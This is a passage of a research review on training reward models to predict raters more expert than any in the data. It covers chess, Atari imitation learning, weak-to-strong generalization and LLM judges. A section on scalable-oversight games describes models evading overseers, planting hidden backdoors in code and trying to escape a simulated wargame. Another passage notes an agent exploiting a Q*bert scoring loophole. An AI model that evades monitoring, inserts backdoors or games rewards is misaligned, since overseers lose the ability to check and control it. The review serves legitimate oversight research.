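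The estimated ranking of raters is more trustworthy than the numbers themselves, which are unreliable. For PIQA, the correlation between the true and estimated rankings was 0.98 in pools of five raters and 0.84 in pools of ten. Across all five simulated datasets, it ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in these larger pools. In two of the three-rater pools, it couldn't exceed 0.87 because two raters were equally good. *REALM* also improved accuracy on both real datasets with two options. The company could therefore use such a method to decide whose comparisons deserve more weight.

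With preferences, unlike with PIQA, the method may also mistake a difference in taste for a lack of expertise. If 30% of raters prefer concise answers, their choices conflict with the majority just as careless choices would, so the method may give them a low expertise number. Gordon and colleagues would preserve this disagreement. Barreto and colleagues recommend that the rules for collecting data distinguish real differences of opinion from denial of facts. The company could do this by asking about security and style separately, and estimating expertise only from the security answers.

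*REALM* gives each rater the same expertise score on every question in a task. The paper proposes, but doesn't test, replacing that score with a weighted sum of the question's features, with separate weights for each rater. A reviewer could then count as an expert on login patches and a novice on page layouts, as in *The Expertise Problem*.

### What public datasets record

There seems to be no published reward model that learns from human preferences and takes the rater's time, credentials and tools as inputs. No public preference dataset seems to record all three either, though existing datasets each contain part of what such a model would need.

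| Data | What was judged | What is known about the raters | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings used for jury learning | Online comments | Identity, education, qualifications, demographics | No comparisons and no agreed correct answer |
| WikiAttack | Whether comments are personal attacks | Identity and agreement with correct labels | No comparisons of AI outputs |
| UltraFeedback | AI-written answers | Nothing, because GPT-4 gave the scores | No human raters |
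| *JudgmentBench* | AI-written legal work | Time taken, and that all are lawyers | No assigned time limits and no novices |
| Ought and Oxford project | Factual claims and estimates | Identity and assigned time limits | No AI outputs and little measurable difference in skill |

Recording which rater made each comparison would take little work. Barreto and colleagues point out that whoever collects the comparisons already has this information and only has to keep an anonymous number for each rater. Gordon and colleagues suggest collecting group membership with a short survey when a rater starts work. Education and work history could go in the same survey. Randomly assigned time limits are harder to add because the developer has to plan for them before collecting any judgments.

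### Why predicting known raters is not enough

The truth-based function and the human simulator could predict all the company's reviewers equally well and still give different answers about the library bug. Testing them on a new reviewer wouldn't distinguish them if that person also missed the bug.

Giving less weight to poor raters can even make a better rater look worse than a typical one. Suppose the company has 1,000 patches, 50 of which contain the library bug. A typical good reviewer judges 90% of the other 950 correctly but approves all 50, so 855 verdicts are correct. An exceptional reviewer does equally well on the 950 and also rejects the 50, for 905 correct verdicts. Suppose the model has learned the right verdicts on the 950 but also the majority's mistake of approving the 50. It agrees with the typical reviewer on 905 patches and with the exceptional one on only 855, so it would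 estimate that the better reviewer has less expertise.

*REALM* in a sense predicts the labels of a perfect rater, because it discards the expertise numbers after training and uses P(y) alone, which is what the formula gives when η is 1. But no model in the paper was more accurate than the best rater in its pool. In the simulations, the best rater was right 90% of the time, and no model exceeded 78%. On WikiAttack, some workers gave the correct label on every item where they could be checked, while the best model reached 93.5%. These results show that a model trained on a pool with many bad raters can recover much of what the good ones know.

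WikiAttack could support a small top-of-range test for skill. Its 4,048 workers agreed with the correct labels between 9% and 100% of the time. A researcher could measure each worker's accuracy on half the comments, hide everyone above 90%, and train a model on the other workers' labels with their accuracy as an input. The researcher would then set that input higher than any accuracy in the training data and compare the model's predictions with the hidden workers' labels on the other half of the comments. As before, the baseline would be the same model's predictions at the highest accuracy in the training data. The most informative comments would be those that most of the remaining workers got wrong and the hidden workers got right.

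## Tests in games and imitation learning of asking for unseen skill

The correct labels in WikiAttack also come from people, so the dataset couldn't show that a predicted rater was better than all of them. Games can show that a program is better than every player it learned from, because the rules determine who won or how many points a player scored. Researchers can therefore train a model on mediocre play, ask it for better play and measure whether it plays better. None of these models judged AI outputs, so their results apply to raters only by analogy.

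### Asking for a higher score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on recorded play from Atari games and simulated robots. At each step, the network received the current situation and the return, meaning the total points the player went on to score from there, and learned to predict the player's next action. To use the network, the researchers entered the return they wanted, let it act, subtracted any points it earned from the target and repeated. The return works like the time field in the company's reward model, except that the researchers could check the game score to see whether the network achieved the return they requested.

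On several tasks, the network's returns closely matched the ones requested. On the Atari game Seaquest, the researchers could also ask for more points than the best recorded game contained, which they took as evidence that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the recorded play was very poor. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the network's main result on Seaquest was 2.5, and a network that imitated the same data without a target scored 2.1. Going slightly beyond such data is closer to predicting a 3-minute review from 2-minute ones than to predicting a 10-hour review.

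Much of the benefit elsewhere came from selecting the better data. On eight robot datasets, where 100 is expert performance, imitating all the recorded play averaged 39.5, imitating only the best tenth averaged 56.7, and the conditioned network averaged 56.1. Conditioning helped more when data were scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, the conditioned network scored 267.5, compared with 138.9 for imitating everything and 28.5 for imitating the best tenth, presumably because it could also learn from the weaker games. This supports the company using all its reviews to predict what its 30-minute reviewers would say, since that prediction stays within the observed range.

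Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. The probability of an action, given the situation and a requested return g, is

P(action | situation, g) = P(action | situation) · P(g | situation, action) / P(g | situation)

The network starts from what the recorded players usually did and favors the actions that more often led to g. If nobody ever achieved g, both probabilities of g are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The network will still output an action, but the data don't determine which one.

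They also proved how far the result can fall short of the request. Suppose a game has H steps worth at most one point each, the recorded players achieve the requested return with probability at least α, and any single step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε. If the target always falls by exactly the points earned, then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

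In a 10-step game where one step in 1,000 departs from its usual outcome, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points if 10% of players achieve the requested return. If only one player in 1,000 achieves it, the limit is about 100 points, which is useless because the game is worth at most 10. If nobody achieves it, α is zero and there is no guarantee, even if the game involves no chance.

### Luck in the record

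When a game does involve chance, asking for a very high return can make play worse. Suppose one option always gives 0.9 points, while another gives 1 point one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only the second option ever scores a full point, so a network asked for 1 will choose it every time and average 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem here, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another example where no request works. Players choose a good action 10% of the time and win 90% of the time when they do. They choose a bad action the other 90% of the time and win only 10% of the time with it. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a network asked to win chooses each one half the time. It wins 50% of its games, which is better than the players' 18% but much worse than the 90% it would win by always choosing the good action.

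The company would have this problem if it conditioned on how often reviewers turned out to be right. Suppose 900 reviewers are right about 60% of patches and 100 are right about 80%, and each judges ten patches. About 16 reviewers will get all ten right, and roughly a third of those will be lucky members of the less accurate group. A model that has learned this would predict that a reviewer with a perfect record is right about 73% of the time. Longer records reduce the problem. Time spent on a review doesn't depend on luck in the same way, because a correct guess doesn't make the review longer.

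A trend in the data can mislead even when the game involves no chance. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a player enters one of two rooms and then has 20 chances to press the correct button. A wrong press ends the scoring. In the rich room, each correct press is worth one point, but the recorded players press correctly only 10% of the time. In the poor room, each correct press is worth half a point, and they press correctly half the time. A total of 5 points is more than fifty times as likely to come from the poor room as from the rich one, and the ratio grows for higher totals. As the developer asks for more points, the network therefore becomes more likely to enter the poor room. The rich room becomes the correct choice only above 10 points, the most a player can score in the poor room, and the data would need more than a hundred billion games to be likely to include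 such a score.

A similar reversal would make the company's extrapolation fail. If reviewers with 30 minutes are more likely than those with 2 minutes to approve a well-documented patch, the trend gives no indication that a reviewer with 10 hours would find the flaw that the documentation hides. Other learning methods avoid the problem in the game by estimating the value of each step and combining the estimates, so they only need the right steps to appear somewhere in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on the return of whole games can't, in general, combine good parts of different games in this way.

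More recent work has mostly tried to avoid extrapolation rather than improve it. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the best return that the data support in each situation, asks for only that return, and proves guarantees for the result. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists reliance on luck as a known limit of asking for very high returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain what the model does for such a target.

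### Asking for a higher chess rating

Chess ratings are closer to rater attributes than returns are, because a rating describes the player rather than the result of one game. In the Elo system, ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals, and a player rated 200 points above their opponent wins about 75% of the time. Each rating is based on many games, so luck affects it less than a single score. The online chess platform Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, so researchers have far more data than any collection of human preferences contains.

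In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 169 million of these games to predict the move a player with a given rating would make. They sorted ratings into bands of 100 points, with one band for everyone up to 1000 and one for everyone over 2000. This design rules out extrapolation, since a developer can't ask for anyone better than the average member of the top band. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that grouping all the strongest players together is a limitation.

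The model does show how judgments of a single position change with skill. In 27% of test positions, the predicted chance of the correct move rose at every step from the lowest band to the highest, while in the other 73% it fell at least once. Some of those drops may be tiny, and in the earlier Maia system, which used a separate network for each rating level, the chance rose at every step in only 1% of positions. But accuracy that rises smoothly on average can hide irregular changes on individual positions, so a developer who extends a separate trend for each patch could get some very strange verdicts. In about 22% of positions, the model predicted a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. The proposal depends on reversals like these continuing to occur above the highest rating in the data.

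Other chess models accept any number as a rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a model called Allie that learns one list of numbers for a weak player, e_weak, and one for a strong player, e_strong. For a player rated k, it uses the mixture

e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Entering 3500 makes γ equal to −0.2, which the arithmetic allows although no training game contains such a value.

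The researchers instead tested Allie on Lichess against people rated from 1000 to 2600, mostly by giving it the opponent's rating and seeing how evenly matched the two were. The best version looked ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, about 50 per move on average, and looked further where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. The version that only predicted moves did much worse, including against opponents rated 2500, even though its training data included games by players at that level.

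This suggests that entering a high rating doesn't replace a strong player's thinking. A grandmaster finds some moves by calculating several moves ahead, and a network that answers immediately may be unable to reproduce the result, however many grandmaster games it has seen. Similarly, a reviewer with 10 hours reaches some verdicts by running tests. A reward model that scores a patch in one step may therefore gain more from running those tests than from a larger number in the time field. But Allie's search also relies on an estimate of who is winning, which it learned from the results of games. The company has no equivalent for most of the work it wants to judge.

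*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture in a newer model, Maia-3, with a rating scale from 0 to 5000. The paper describes the upper end as the level of a chess engine, a program much stronger than any person. But all the games used to teach Maia-3 about ratings were between people, so even the strongest player's rating is represented by a mixture with at least about 40% of the weak end, and the model has no examples of play at a rating of 4000. Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for the best previous system, but this measure can't test the upper part of the scale because no person plays at that level. To test it, a developer would have to set the rating to 4000 and have the model play games. No one seems to have published such a test for any of these models.

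A model can also ignore the rating it receives. *ChessGPT* (2023) found that the quality of a language model's moves hardly changed with the rating stated in the prompt, and suggests that the model may have learned the same average way of playing for every rating. The company should therefore check, before extrapolating, that changing the time field within the observed range changes the predicted verdicts in the right way.

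*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite case, in which a model that was never given players' ratings still represented them internally. A simple readout from the network estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points. The error for an untrained network was 215, because most players in the data had similar ratings, so the trained network was only 65 points better. The paper hypothesizes that this estimate of skill influences which move the model picks. If so, a model given a careless early verdict might continue to predict a careless reviewer, even if the time field is set to 10 hours.

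One chess result is more encouraging. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes players and their ratings in ordinary text, predicts higher-rated players' moves more accurately because stronger players are more consistent. Better reviewers might be easier to predict for the same reason. But greater skill doesn't always make people more predictable. Maia-2 was slightly less accurate for players rated over 2000 (53.9%) than for those between 1600 and 2000 (54.2%).

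### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from demonstrations, have gone beyond their data more often. In their most relevant work, they extrapolate the quality of the behavior rather than the quality of a judge. The method called T-REX, published in 2019, starts with several attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give each moment s of an attempt a reward R̂(s), so that better attempts have higher totals:

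P(attempt j ranked above attempt i) = σ(Σ R̂(s) over j − Σ R̂(s) over i)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a total reward as the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Suppose a simulated robot covers one meter in its worst attempt, two in the next and three in its best. A network can fit this ranking by giving a reward for each meter. The algorithm may then find a way to cover ten meters, although none of the attempts it was shown did so.

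*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that removes the need for someone to rank the attempts. D-REX first trains a network to imitate a mediocre demonstrator. It then has the network attempt the task while replacing some of its actions with random ones. For the Atari games, the network made 20 attempts at each of five levels of random actions (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). D-REX assumes that an attempt with fewer random actions is better, ranks the attempts accordingly and gives the ranking to T-REX. The researchers checked this assumption against the true scores and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

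They also proved a condition that guarantees a result better than the demonstrator's:

J* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J* is the score of the best possible behavior, J_D is the demonstrator's average score, and e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. The discount factor γ (unrelated to the γ in Allie's mixture) sets how much later rewards count, and d measures how much the behavior the algorithm finds differs from the best possible behavior. If γ is 0.99, each reward counts 1% less than the one before it, so a task that gives at most 1 point per step is worth at most 100 in total. With e at 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must be more than 2 + d points below the best possible score. With e at 0.5, the term is 100 and the guarantee can never apply.

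The condition is easiest to satisfy when the demonstrator is poor. The difficult part is e, because it covers every situation, including those no demonstrator reached, and because a developer can't calculate it without knowing the true reward.

The method beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The first two rows are simulated robots, and the others are Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Plain imitation | D-REX |
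|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 1,122 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. For each task, Brown and colleagues ran the final training three times and reported the run with the best true score, which a developer without a true score couldn't do. On Q*bert, the program exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so even an outside measure of success can reward something its designers didn't intend. On Pong, the method did much worse than plain imitation.

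Brown and colleagues also ran something close to a top-of-range test. They used the learned reward to score new attempts by agents that had trained for longer, and many of these attempts were better than the demonstrations. On most tasks, the predicted scores correlated fairly strongly with the true scores. This is good evidence that a reward learned from poor behavior can recognize better behavior. If the company's reviewers rank novices' patches correctly and the reward model then has to score an expert's patch, the company could rely on the same effect.

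The result is much weaker evidence that a model can predict a better reviewer, because T-REX starts from a trustworthy ranking. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* showed that behavior alone can't determine what a person wants, and Brown and colleagues present rankings as a way to supply some of the missing information. The proposal would rank reviewers, and the company would have to assume that reviews that take longer are better. That assumption failed on GPT-4's wrong answers, because the freelancers became more confident in those answers after researching them.

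D-REX can also reward a consistent error, because it gives a higher reward to whatever is more common in the less noisy attempts. If the demonstrator always takes an unnecessary detour, random actions will disrupt it, so the detour will be most common in the least noisy attempts and the learned reward may favor it. The company would have the same problem if it created worse reviews by randomly changing verdicts. A model trained on that comparison could learn what a less random reviewer would say, but a mistake that most reviewers share would look like part of good reviewing. Shortening the time limit is a better way to produce worse reviews, because it can also change which mistakes people make.

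*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether more noise always means worse performance in complex tasks. Its method infers each demonstrator's expertise from a dataset of mixed quality, without a ranking. It also warns that training against a fixed learned reward can go wrong when the agent reaches situations the demonstrations don't cover, a danger for any reward model.

### Outplaying the players in the data

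A model can also surpass its training data without being asked for more skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. In 300 games each against the chess engine Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

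The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks among moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it always plays the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the others make six different blunders, 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model blunders 60% of the time, but near zero it always plays the best move. The low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, so a model trained on players who are each right in only 40% of positions like this could be right in all of them.

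Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model needs a low temperature to surpass the best player it learned from. If each player is equally likely to supply any given move, a perfectly trained model at a temperature of 1 reproduces the average player, and an average can't exceed the best. At a low enough temperature, the model can surpass a single player who makes random mistakes, or a group of players who are each expert in different kinds of positions. In the experiments, only the models at low temperatures outperformed the players in their training data. Lowering the temperature of the first model from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The improvement seems to come from avoiding blunders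 at a few decisive moments.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most people make. If 60% of players take a piece that is a trap, the model at a low temperature always takes it. This may be why the third model failed. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Consistent with this, they found that moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in positions with many recorded moves. They also say that their result involves only the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

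An ordinary reward model already gets most of this improvement, because it also ranks the better answer first whenever most raters prefer it. The gain of about 500 rating points in chess therefore supports averaging many raters rather than conditioning on their attributes. The third model's failure suggests that even averaging may not help much with the company's careful reviewers, who may make few random mistakes, like the 1500 players.

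Chess is also unusually well suited to voting. A position often has thirty or more legal moves, so the best move can win with 40% of the votes if the mistaken votes are spread across many others. When raters choose between two answers, all the mistaken votes go to the same wrong answer, so a right answer with 40% of the votes loses. The company could recover some of this advantage by asking reviewers to name the flaw they found, since reviewers who are right tend to name the same flaw, while those who are wrong may name many different ones.

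### A test that chess would allow

A proper test of asking for unseen skill is now possible. A researcher could train a model like Allie on games by players rated up to 1500, with the rating as an input, and then set that input to 2000. The model could then play a few hundred games against an engine of known strength, which would require few resources. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

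The comparison would have to separate extrapolation from voting. A model asked for 2000 at a low temperature might beat every player in its data just because the temperature removed their random mistakes. The baseline should therefore be the same model at the same temperature, asked for 1500. Limiting the training data to 1500 is a good choice because the third model gained little from voting at that level, so any improvement from asking for 2000 would be easier to attribute to the request. The researcher should also run both versions with Allie's search, since a model might represent a stronger player's aims correctly but fail to calculate the moves.

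Even a clear success would come from a favorable case. The board shows everything needed to find the best move, whereas a reviewer may not know about the library bug that makes a patch unsafe. The data would also contain millions of games at every rating up to the cutoff, while the company might have only a few hundred reviews at its longest time limit.

Some of the company's work eventually produces something like a win or a loss. A patch may cause a security breach within a year, or run for years without trouble, and the company could use such results to rate its reviewers much as Lichess rates players. But where there are enough of these results, it could train the reward model on them directly and wouldn't need to predict a 10-hour verdict. The proposal is most useful for work such as research plans and short stories, where no later result shows who judged correctly. The company could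 develop its method on patches with known outcomes and then apply it to plans and stories, but it would have to assume that extra time and skill improve both kinds of judgment in the same way.

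## Tests with language models as raters and as predictors of experts

Researchers can run similar experiments on text with language models. A small model can label the training data in place of the hurried reviewer, and researchers can check whether a larger model trained on those labels judges better than the small one. They can score both models against known correct answers or a stronger model's judgments, so they don't have to pay for long reviews.

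### A weak model as the rater

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, run at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. To see how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

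PGR = (student − weak rater) / (ceiling − weak rater)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the weak rater is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the PGR is 50%.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the labels |
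| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest raters, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the answers, without the preferences |

On the language benchmarks, the reward for confidence raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model taught the largest. But results were worst on reward modeling, the most relevant task. Its "correct" labels were the human preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student therefore had trouble recovering even ordinary raters' judgments from a weak model's imitation of them, while the company wants judgments better than any its raters made.

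Training through intermediate models resembles the company's plan to reach 10 hours of review time by repeatedly predicting what a reviewer would say if given three times as long. Several small steps worked better than one large step in chess, but made no difference in preliminary tests of reward modeling.

The students had no information about how good their rater was, so these experiments measured whether a student surpasses its rater by default. They didn't test whether a developer can ask the student to predict a better rater's ratings.

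### Copying the rater's mistakes

A student that fits the weak labels perfectly copies every mistake and has a PGR of zero. The students that Burns and colleagues trained must have copied some mistakes, because they agreed with their raters more often than the raters were right. When the student was much larger than its rater, its accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

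Later theory suggests why. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes small image-recognition networks and finds that, with abundant data, the student corrects its rater's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a similar balance in simpler models, where a quantity such as the number of labeled examples must be small enough that the student doesn't learn the rater's errors but large enough that it learns the right answer. In the setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth because both the original model and the labels are biased.

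In a more encouraging result from 2023, larger students copied fewer of the rater's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This might mean that capable models tend to learn the truth-based function rather than the human simulator.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this would hold with human raters, because people and small models make mistakes for different reasons. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, and nothing in a large model's training prepares it to predict them. But its training text contains many human mistakes, including bad arguments, popular misconceptions and hasty reviews, so a person may be much easier for a large model to imitate than a smaller model is. People also make mistakes because they are tired, want to finish the job or have just read something persuasive, and a small model's labels may contain few mistakes like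 these.

A second difference makes the results look too good. Many of the test questions, or similar ones, were probably in the students' training text with human answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out something the student had already seen. By contrast, nobody has written down what a 10-hour review would find in the company's new patches. Burns and colleagues suggest checking how much these differences matter by having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

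### Mistakes that disagreement can't reveal

If the company uses several weak raters, it has to decide which ones to trust. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies this choice for linear students, which are much simpler than language models. Such a student learns only the parts of a rater's error that it can represent, so a rater with large errors that the student can't represent can be more useful than a more accurate rater whose errors it copies. In one of the paper's examples, the raters have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

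The labels alone don't show which kind of error a rater makes. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two raters give exactly the same labels but the truth differs. A student trained on the first rater's labels is worse than that rater in one world and better in the other. The best mixture of the two raters weights them 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and the reverse in the other. A developer can't determine which world they are in from unlabeled data, however much they have.

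Disagreements between raters show how their errors differ, but not the bias they share. If the truth were higher by some amount and every rater's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would not change. Li and Cai's remedy is a set of correct labels. The number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, rather than on the size of the student. Patches with planted flaws could supply some of these correct labels for the company.

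### Deciding which weak labels to use

Other researchers try to avoid the worst labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize questions that the student can already answer, so that those questions don't need weak labels. With GPT-2 as the rater, this method's PGR on three question-answering tasks was 65%, 15% and 35%, compared with 61%, −11% and 27% for the reward for confidence. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak rater, which matters most on unfamiliar data, where confident wrong labels can be very damaging.

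These methods use label quality to choose training data. Nobody seems to have given the student each label's quality as an input and then asked it for labels better than any in the data. This would be easy to test with model raters. A researcher could collect labels from judges of five sizes, train a student with the judge's size as an input, and ask it to predict the labels of a sixth, larger judge. The most informative questions would be those the sixth judge gets wrong, because a student that predicts the judge would repeat its mistakes, while one that outputs its best estimate of the truth when the size is large might not.

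Automated research has recently produced a much higher PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose training methods, run experiments and try again. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 23% on a chat dataset, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

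The agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server and get feedback that the company wouldn't have for 10-hour verdicts. They may also have found methods that work on that dataset and little else. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results then vanished in production.

### When the gap in skill grows

A better overseer helps only if its skill keeps up with that of the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures this with games in which one model tries to evade another's oversight. Each model gets one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The paper plots these ratings against the model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

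The researchers assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again when further ability no longer helps. In a simple counting game, the ratings roughly followed all three parts of this curve.

| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
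| Mafia | Finds the hidden killer among the players | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Picks the right side after two models argue | Helps the overseer only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a hidden flaw that a model put in a program | Helps both sides, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops a simulated AI system from escaping | Helps mostly the overseer | 9.4% |

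The last column gives estimated percentages for opponents 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Engels and colleagues computed them by assuming that the straight lines continue and using the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The estimates are therefore extrapolations too, and an overseer's skill might level off just above the strongest model tested. The figure for Debate looks high only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. On BoolQ, one of the four question sets used for Debate, greater ability barely helped either side.

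Backdoor Code is closest to the company's work, and the overseer's line was nearly flat there. If human reviewers are similar, a predicted reviewer with more general skill might find few additional flaws. The opponents' improvement is less worrying than it looks, because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often but weren't better at hiding them. The backdoors were also simple enough that people would often have found them obvious.

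### Larger judges and longer reasoning

A model judge's size resembles a rater's expertise, and how much it reasons before answering resembles a rater's time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters to resist known biases, then tested them. Accuracy rose gradually with size. A measure of bias also fell with size for judges that write out a verdict, but it stayed about the same for judges trained, like reward models, to give better answers higher scores. In the earlier formula, a larger judge of this second kind may have a higher β with little change in b.

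Reasoning and model size also interact. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges of the same size and design with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning had less room to improve larger judges because they were already more accurate without it. GPQA suggested the opposite pattern for people, where extra time does little for those who lack the knowledge to use it. A curve fitted to model judges might therefore poorly predict how time and expertise combine in people.

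More reasoning can also make judgments much worse. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) tested how well models predict prosecutors' decisions to bring charges or drop the case. These are its results for GPT-5.4, averaged over eight runs. For each kind of decision, the score combines the share of actual decisions the model identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

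| Reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Low | 0.73 |
| Medium | 0.71 |
| High | 0.72 |
| Extra high | 0.45 |

A straight line through the first four scores predicts about 0.70 for the highest setting, and a curve that levels off would predict about 0.72, both far too high. A developer who had tested only the first four settings would therefore have had no warning of the collapse. It may have a technical cause, such as answers that the model failed to finish. Other models behaved differently, and moderate reasoning helped three of them on a finer version of the task.

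### Predicting experienced researchers

Before asking a model to predict someone better than its experts, a developer should check that it can predict the experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested this on AI safety research, which has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing them in pairs.

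The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The models had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. Scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the preference 77% of the time.

The nineteen models tested scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, was outside the range that guessing would normally produce. Even that result might be luck, because the best of nineteen models guessing independently would reach about 60% more than a third of the time. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

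Baig and colleagues also asked models either to predict how researchers from these organizations would choose or to give their own preference. Fable 5 scored 60% both ways, while Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting the researchers' choices and 62% when giving its own preference. Other models did better when predicting the researchers' choices. Differences of this size aren't reliable with 92 pairs, but the results don't suggest that asking models to predict raters' choices generally works better than asking for their own preference.

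In another condition, the prompt included many researchers' scores, comments and stated confidence, from before and after the discussions. This gave the models much of what a rater-conditioned reward model would receive. When the prompt also contained the scoring instructions, adding these examples raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reward model could easily learn similar rules from rater attributes, but they would be of little use for predicting what a more careful researcher would think.

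The models and the people made partly different errors. The order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Of the researchers' disagreements, 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. More time and better search might remove many of these. Extra time may not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

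Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. This filtering makes the benchmark more consistent, but it can't remove a bias the researchers share. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so a model could lose many points by failing to predict that person's taste. Someone with better judgment than these ten researchers would also sometimes disagree with them, though presumably less than half the time.

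### Training on a few hundred expert ratings

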